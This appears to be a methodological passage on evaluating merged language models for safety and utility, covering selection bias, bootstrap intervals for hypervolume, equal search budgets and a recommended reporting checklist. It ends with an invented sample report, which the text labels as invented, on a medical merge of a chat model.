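The error margin for a single model is too narrow when that model was chosen for having the best score among many, as with the 20 checkpoints above. If 100 merges all had a true attack success rate of 18% and independent errors, the lowest rate measured on 400 prompts would average about 13%, roughly 5 points too low. Real merges are tested on the same prompts and share weights, so their errors are correlated and this bias is smaller, but it still grows with the number of merges compared.

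Noise can also create a trade-off where none exists. Suppose two merges both have true scores of (0.8, 0.7), but their measured scores are (0.82, 0.68) and (0.78, 0.72). Neither measured model dominates the other, so the plot shows a short downward-sloping front. Relative to the reference point (0.5, 0.4), the measured hypervolume is 0.101, while the true value is 0.09. The measured hypervolume is therefore 12% too high, even though the errors on each score average to zero across the two merges.

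*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) shows that noise in the scores can make solutions look better on standard measures. Branke added random errors to the scores of a fixed set of solutions and measured the set's distance from the true front. As the largest error rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the apparent distance fell from 6.4 to 4.2. He then simulated users who each chose a solution by its noisy scores. When he measured the distance using the true scores of their choices, it rose from 6.4 to 8.3.

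Held-out prompts correct most of the bias. The developer chooses merges using one set of prompts, then scores the chosen merges on a separate set. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SOTA or Luck?* to measure the bias in 14 sets of language model scores. They split the test questions in half 200 times, picked the top model on one half and rescored it on the other. Its score changed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, mostly because its score on the first half was too high.

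They also propose a correction for leaderboards that have no spare questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, it lowers the top score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. The largest corrections, 3.1 and 3.9 points, were on tests with only 50 questions, and many attack tests are the same size. Halving the bias requires about four times as many questions.

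The bias can arise before anyone compares methods. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied developers who try many prompts and report the best one's score on the same questions. That score was 1 to 3 points above the paper's reference value. Much of this gap probably reflects a real advantage of the chosen prompt, because the reference weights all shortlisted prompts nearly equally, and the best prompt should beat the average. Choosing the prompt on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other gives a fairer estimate of the bias, and it lowered the reported accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

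Zhang and colleagues recommend freezing the shortlist when tuning ends and using separate questions for the final scores. For merging, this means fixing the rule for choosing a merge before looking at the held-out results. Switching to a different merge because of those results brings the bias back. Recomputing the hypervolume of several merges from held-out scores also leaves some bias, since even two identical merges can form a false front. A single merge chosen in advance at a utility floor avoids this remaining bias.

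### Intervals for hypervolume

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, show how to put an error margin on a comparison of two curves. They joined the lower layers of a chat model to the upper layers of its base model and varied the layer where the two meet. They then compared the diversity and quality of the merged models' outputs with those from temperature sampling, which makes a model's word choices more random.

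They calculated the interval with a paired bootstrap, which repeats the following steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw 500 inputs at random from the 500 test inputs, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate every model's average scores on that draw, then the reference point and both hypervolumes.
3. Record the difference between the two hypervolumes.

The interval is the middle 95% of these differences. Both methods use the same draw, so an unusually easy set of inputs helps both.

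For translation with LLaMA 2, the merges had a hypervolume of 0.044 for word diversity against quality, compared with 0.016 for temperature sampling with the chat model. The interval for the difference was 0.026 to 0.029, so chance in the choice of inputs is unlikely to explain it. With Qwen 2.5 and diversity of meaning, the merges scored 0.0115 and sampling with the base model scored 0.0120. The interval for that difference was −0.0009 to 0.0002, so neither method was clearly better. Sumita and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons, because about one in twenty comparisons with no real difference would otherwise look significant.

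A safety study should measure the same number of points for each method. Sumita and colleagues compared 31 or 27 merges with only 11 temperatures, which may have favored the merges because extra points can only enlarge a measured hypervolume.

The reference point should also be chosen in advance. One study used the lower of the base and chat models' scores on each measure. The Qwen chat model scored below its base model on quality, probably because its prompts lacked the usual chat format, so this formatting choice affected the reference point. Temperature sampling had a hypervolume of zero in six of the 16 comparisons, which hides how close its results came to the reference point.

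Safety and utility usually come from different test sets, so the bootstrap has to draw harmful prompts and domain questions separately. The bootstrap doesn't remove selection bias, because each draw reuses the prompts on which the winning model scored well by chance. The ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable when several models are nearly tied, so Xu and colleagues draw fewer questions than the test contains and rescale the result.

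### Tuning and search budgets

Uneven tuning can affect results more than random noise does. Xin and colleagues simulated small searches over three learning rates, each ten times the one before, and shifted the starting value nine times. The best result varied 6 to 7 times as much between these searches as between random seeds at a fixed learning rate. If the search was coarse, error bars from repeated seeds are therefore far too small. A merging study that tries coefficients in steps of 0.2 has the same weakness, especially at coefficients near the chat model, where Hu and colleagues saw safety drop abruptly.

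The ranking also depended on how much each task counted. When French made up 90% of the overall score and Chinese 10%, MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm, another method that adjusts task weights during training. With equal weights, both beat MGDA. A well-chosen fixed data mixture beat all three at every weighting. Researchers who report one average of safety and utility have chosen one such weighting, often without giving a reason.

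Xin and colleagues suspect that poor tuning explains many published disagreements. For plain weighted training on a set of face photographs, four earlier studies reported average errors between 8.7% and 10.0%. Xin and colleagues got 8.7% on the validation data used for tuning and 9.2% on the test data. This half-point difference is larger than the differences between the methods they tested, so a study that reports validation scores for only one method can easily make that method look best.

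Equal search budgets reduce these problems, but studies rarely use them. *RegMean++* (2025) tried five settings for its own method, ten for task arithmetic and 30 for TIES. On two of the four base models, the best coefficient for task arithmetic was 0.1, the lowest value tried. When the best setting lies at the edge of the range, the search should continue past that edge. Hitit and colleagues found that task arithmetic and TIES respond differently to the same coefficient, so using the same range for every method doesn't solve this.

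Publishing search budgets at least lets readers judge the comparison. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) searched for better program code around a language model. They report that their method tried about 100 candidates per task and that two of the methods they compared it with tried 25, so part of its lead may come from the longer search.

The number of merges is a reasonable unit for the budget when testing uses most of the compute. Some methods need other units. According to *αTransfer* (2026), methods that optimise coefficients by gradient descent avoid repeated testing but have to hold several models in memory at once. The paper's own approach moves the search to a smaller model. A fair account of the budget includes the work that a count of merges leaves out, for example by reporting total GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues compare methods at four budgets, which shows whether one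 method keeps its lead when both get more time.

### What a report should contain

1. The base model and every ingredient, with the data and method behind each update, and their scores on the same tests. A merge can inherit a weakness from any of them.
2. All merges tried, including failures, with their settings and scores. Readers can then apply their own reference point or utility floor and see how many candidates the winner had to beat.
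3. The search budget and range for each method, as equal as possible. Aakanksha and colleagues' comparison of merging with mixing was uneven in this respect.
4. A baseline that trains on safety and domain data together at several ratios. Without it, a merging curve can't show whether other models do better.
5. A baseline that only scales the domain update up and down. If it traces the same curve, a more complicated merging method has added nothing.
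6. Attack success rates on fixed prompts and under at least two adaptive attacks, since one weak attack can make a model look safe.
7. The share of harmless requests refused, using prompts that sound dangerous, since ordinary utility tests miss this.
8. The share of incoherent replies, counted separately from safe and harmful ones, because judges disagree about how to grade nonsense.
9. The rule for choosing a merge, fixed before the final test, with held-out scores and paired intervals for the main comparisons.

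A single safety score would hide the differences between items 6, 7 and 8, but it can still be a useful summary if the separate scores appear beside it.

### A sample report on an invented merge

The model, the team and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The team wanted to add medical knowledge to the chat model Linden-8B and required at least 70% accuracy on exam questions. The medical update was a rank-16 LoRA, trained from Linden-8B on 20,000 questions. The safety update was the weights of Linden-8B minus those of a copy trained on 500 harmful answers. The team tested a merge that adds the safety update only to selected layers, and compared it with two baselines, scaling the medical update and training on mixed data.

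The team tested 40 settings of each method on the same 400 harmful prompts and 1,000 medical questions. The selective merge used all combinations of eight thresholds and five shares, scaling used coefficients from 0.05 to 2 in steps of 0.05, and mixed training used all combinations of eight data ratios and five learning rates. The team published the scores of all 120 models. Before the search, it decided to choose the model with the lowest attack success rate on fixed prompts among those with at least 72% accuracy. The requirement was 70%, and the extra two points allowed for noise.

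The table gives results on new prompts, in percent. The attacked rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the plain request, a gradient search or a set of known framings worked.

| Model | Medical accuracy | Fixed prompts | Attacked | Harmless refused | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linden-8B | 62.0 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Full medical update | 74.0 | 19.0 | 46.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
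| Scaled medical update | 72.1 | 13.5 | 38.5 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Selective merge | 71.8 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| Mixed training | 72.6 | 8.5 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Both of the selective merge's scores were worse on new prompts than on the search prompts, where it had 73.4% accuracy and 6.5% attack success. Its accuracy on the new prompts has a margin of error of 2.8 points, so it may fall slightly short of the required 70%. Repeating the medical training with two other seeds gave attack success rates of 8.3% and 10.8% on fixed prompts.

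Compared with scaling, the selective merge lowered attack success on fixed prompts by 4.5 points (95% interval 2.0 to 7.0). Under attack, it did 2.5 points better, but the interval ran from 6.6 points better to 1.6 points worse. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts was also 6.0 points higher (3.6 to 8.4), so some of its apparent safety may come from refusing more often in general.

Mixed training was about as accurate as the selective merge and about as safe on fixed prompts. It was 6.0 points safer under attack (1.5 to 10.5), and its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 4.4 points lower (2.1 to 6.7). The team concluded that the loss of safety in its merges was at least partly avoidable, and chose mixed training for the product. The 40 mixed training runs took 310 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for the 40 selective merges.
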